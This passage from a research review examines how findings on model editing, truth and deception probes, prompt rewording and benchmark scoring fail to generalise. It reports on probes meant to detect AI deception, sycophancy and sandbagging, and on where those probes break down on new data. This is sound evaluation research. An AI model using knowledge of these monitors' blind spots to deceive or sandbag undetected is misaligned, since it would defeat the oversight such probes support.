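The unedited model is a necessary control because it also lost 0.20, so reading the false statement accounts for part of each drop. The extra loss was 0.26 for ROME and 0.22 for MEMIT, but only 0.05 for fine-tuning. MEMIT scored best on the original questions, while fine-tuning scored best on the new ones. Across three models, all eight combinations of model and method lost more than the unedited model, though one lost only slightly more. However, fine-tuning's edits are less likely to hold when someone rewords the edited fact.

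The test questions can also cause apparent failures. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the expected answer on only about 33% of 2,000 questions from ZsRE, another standard dataset. If an edited model gets a question wrong that the unedited model also got wrong, that is not evidence that the edit damaged its knowledge.

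### Truth and deception probes

Many truth probes work almost perfectly on the dataset used to train them, but their performance on other datasets varies widely. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge datasets worked on the other two, but most other combinations transferred poorly. A probe trained on six datasets together did not work well on the seventh. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better transfer. In capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and short question answering.

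In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of true and false statements: factual, logical, fictional, ethical and definitional. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four, but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two datasets of lies.

In one of these datasets, the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, and true statements counted as lies because they went against that request. A probe that tracks truth perfectly would reverse the labels in the second dataset, so a low score there is a failure only if the probe is claimed to detect dishonesty.

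A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain usually misses it. This is compatible with the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found, because they tested their probe on a dataset left out of training. A probe used on an unfamiliar kind of prompt must also work on data unlike what it was trained on.

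Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained only 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary explained 98%. A low cosine between directions from two wordings therefore does not by itself show that the probes will disagree on new prompts.

Negation can reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they consistently ranked false statements as truer than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms, but tests on the original form alone would have given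 no reason to prefer them.

Deception probes usually fail less dramatically. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets:

| New dataset | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
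| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The model's activations contained the information needed for all three, but the role-play probe relied partly on features specific to role-play. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe the sentences at both extremes of 100 directions and judge which directions would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. So although top sentences gave a misleading picture of BERT's neurons, they can still help to choose directions if someone tests the choice on new data.

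A probe matched to its dataset may also be too weak to rely on. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of their instruction pairs for each of ten deception datasets after seeing the results, and the average AUROC was still only 0.797.

### Prompting techniques and reworded evaluations

Vaugrante and colleagues retested five published effects of adding text to a prompt: asking the model to think step by step, casting it as an expert, making an emotional appeal, repeating the question, and describing the user as well or poorly educated. They tested six models available in mid-2024 on 750 hand-checked questions. Only repeating the question had a significant overall effect, and only in the two Llama 3 models.

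The original and retest results differ most for step-by-step reasoning. The 2022 paper that introduced this wording reported an average gain of about 36%, while the retest found no average change. The change of model is a likely explanation, because newer models often reason step by step without being told to. The original effect may have been real in the models of 2022.

The retest had little chance of detecting the smaller effects. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly, comparing two independent sets of 750 answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about six percentage points. The original paper on repeating the question reported a gain of 2.7%. A paired test would have been more sensitive, since both conditions used the same questions.

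One of the original claims was weak before anyone retested it. The paper on emotional appeals reported a relative improvement of 115%, but focused on the best of 11 appeals. Vaugrante and colleagues used the published figures to calculate the average over all 11 and got 2.58%.

In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment evaluations. They gave 14 models 26 variations of prompts that tested honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. The variations ranged from typos to changes of tone, and their effects were mostly inconsistent. Presenting a request as hypothetical tended to increase sycophancy, especially in less capable models, but this trend came largely from a few weak Llama models.

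This design can show very little about how often rewording matters. It had two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, so any interval for the average prompt would be extremely wide, however many models and variations the participants tested. Testing 26 variations on three evaluations also gives 78 comparisons, of which about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores changed more between wordings than between repeated runs. This supports the claim that wording can affect these scores, but doesn't show how often it does.

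### Errors in scoring

A new prompt can make a model look worse when only the format of its answer has changed. Many benchmarks score answers with fixed rules that look for one format and mark anything else wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares such rules with a language model as judge, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. In one case, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with the fixed rules and 0.005 with the judge. Well-designed rules gave results as stable as the judge's. *Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring.

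That explanation doesn't cover patching experiments or probes, which don't need to extract a written answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed the logits and found that the template typically affects them more than the question does. Both results can be right, because a template can shift many logits together without changing which answer has the highest one. When a behavioural finding fails on a new template, reading a sample of the outputs is a quick way to check whether the model changed its answer or only how it wrote it.

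### Reported failure rates

The rates below can't be meaningfully averaged because their denominators count different things, from questions to whole techniques. When a study appears twice, its two rows come from different tests with different definitions of failure.

| Finding | Denominator | What counts as failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT neuron tracks a word (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Word–neuron pairs with a steady trend in one collection | No steady trend in at least one of the other three | 92% to 94% |
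| IOI circuit (Nainani and colleagues) | 2 new prompt types | Circuit outperforms the full model | 2 of 2 |
| IOI circuit (Nainani and colleagues) | 26 attention heads | Head absent from the new circuits | 0 of 26 |
| Circuits for task variants (Rai and colleagues) | 272 transfers between variants | Shortfall above the noise floor | 37% |
| Two heads suppress copying (Dotsinski and colleagues) | 23 subject categories | False answers still outnumber factual ones | 20 of 23 |
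| Two heads suppress copying (Dotsinski and colleagues) | 5 new opening words | No rise in factual answers | 0 of 5 |
| Edits leave other facts alone (Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues) | 8 combinations of model and method | Larger drop than in the unedited model | 8 of 8 |
| Role-play deception probe (Yoo and Skapars) | 3 new datasets | AUROC at least 0.2 below a probe trained on that dataset | 2 of 3 |
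| Steering vectors (Braun and colleagues) | Test questions from 36 datasets | Effect in the opposite direction | About a third |
| Prompting techniques (Vaugrante and colleagues) | 5 techniques | No significant overall effect in any of six models | 4 of 5 |
| Maths scores on GSM-Symbolic (Długosz and colleagues) | 20 models | Significant drop on altered problems | 8 of 20 |
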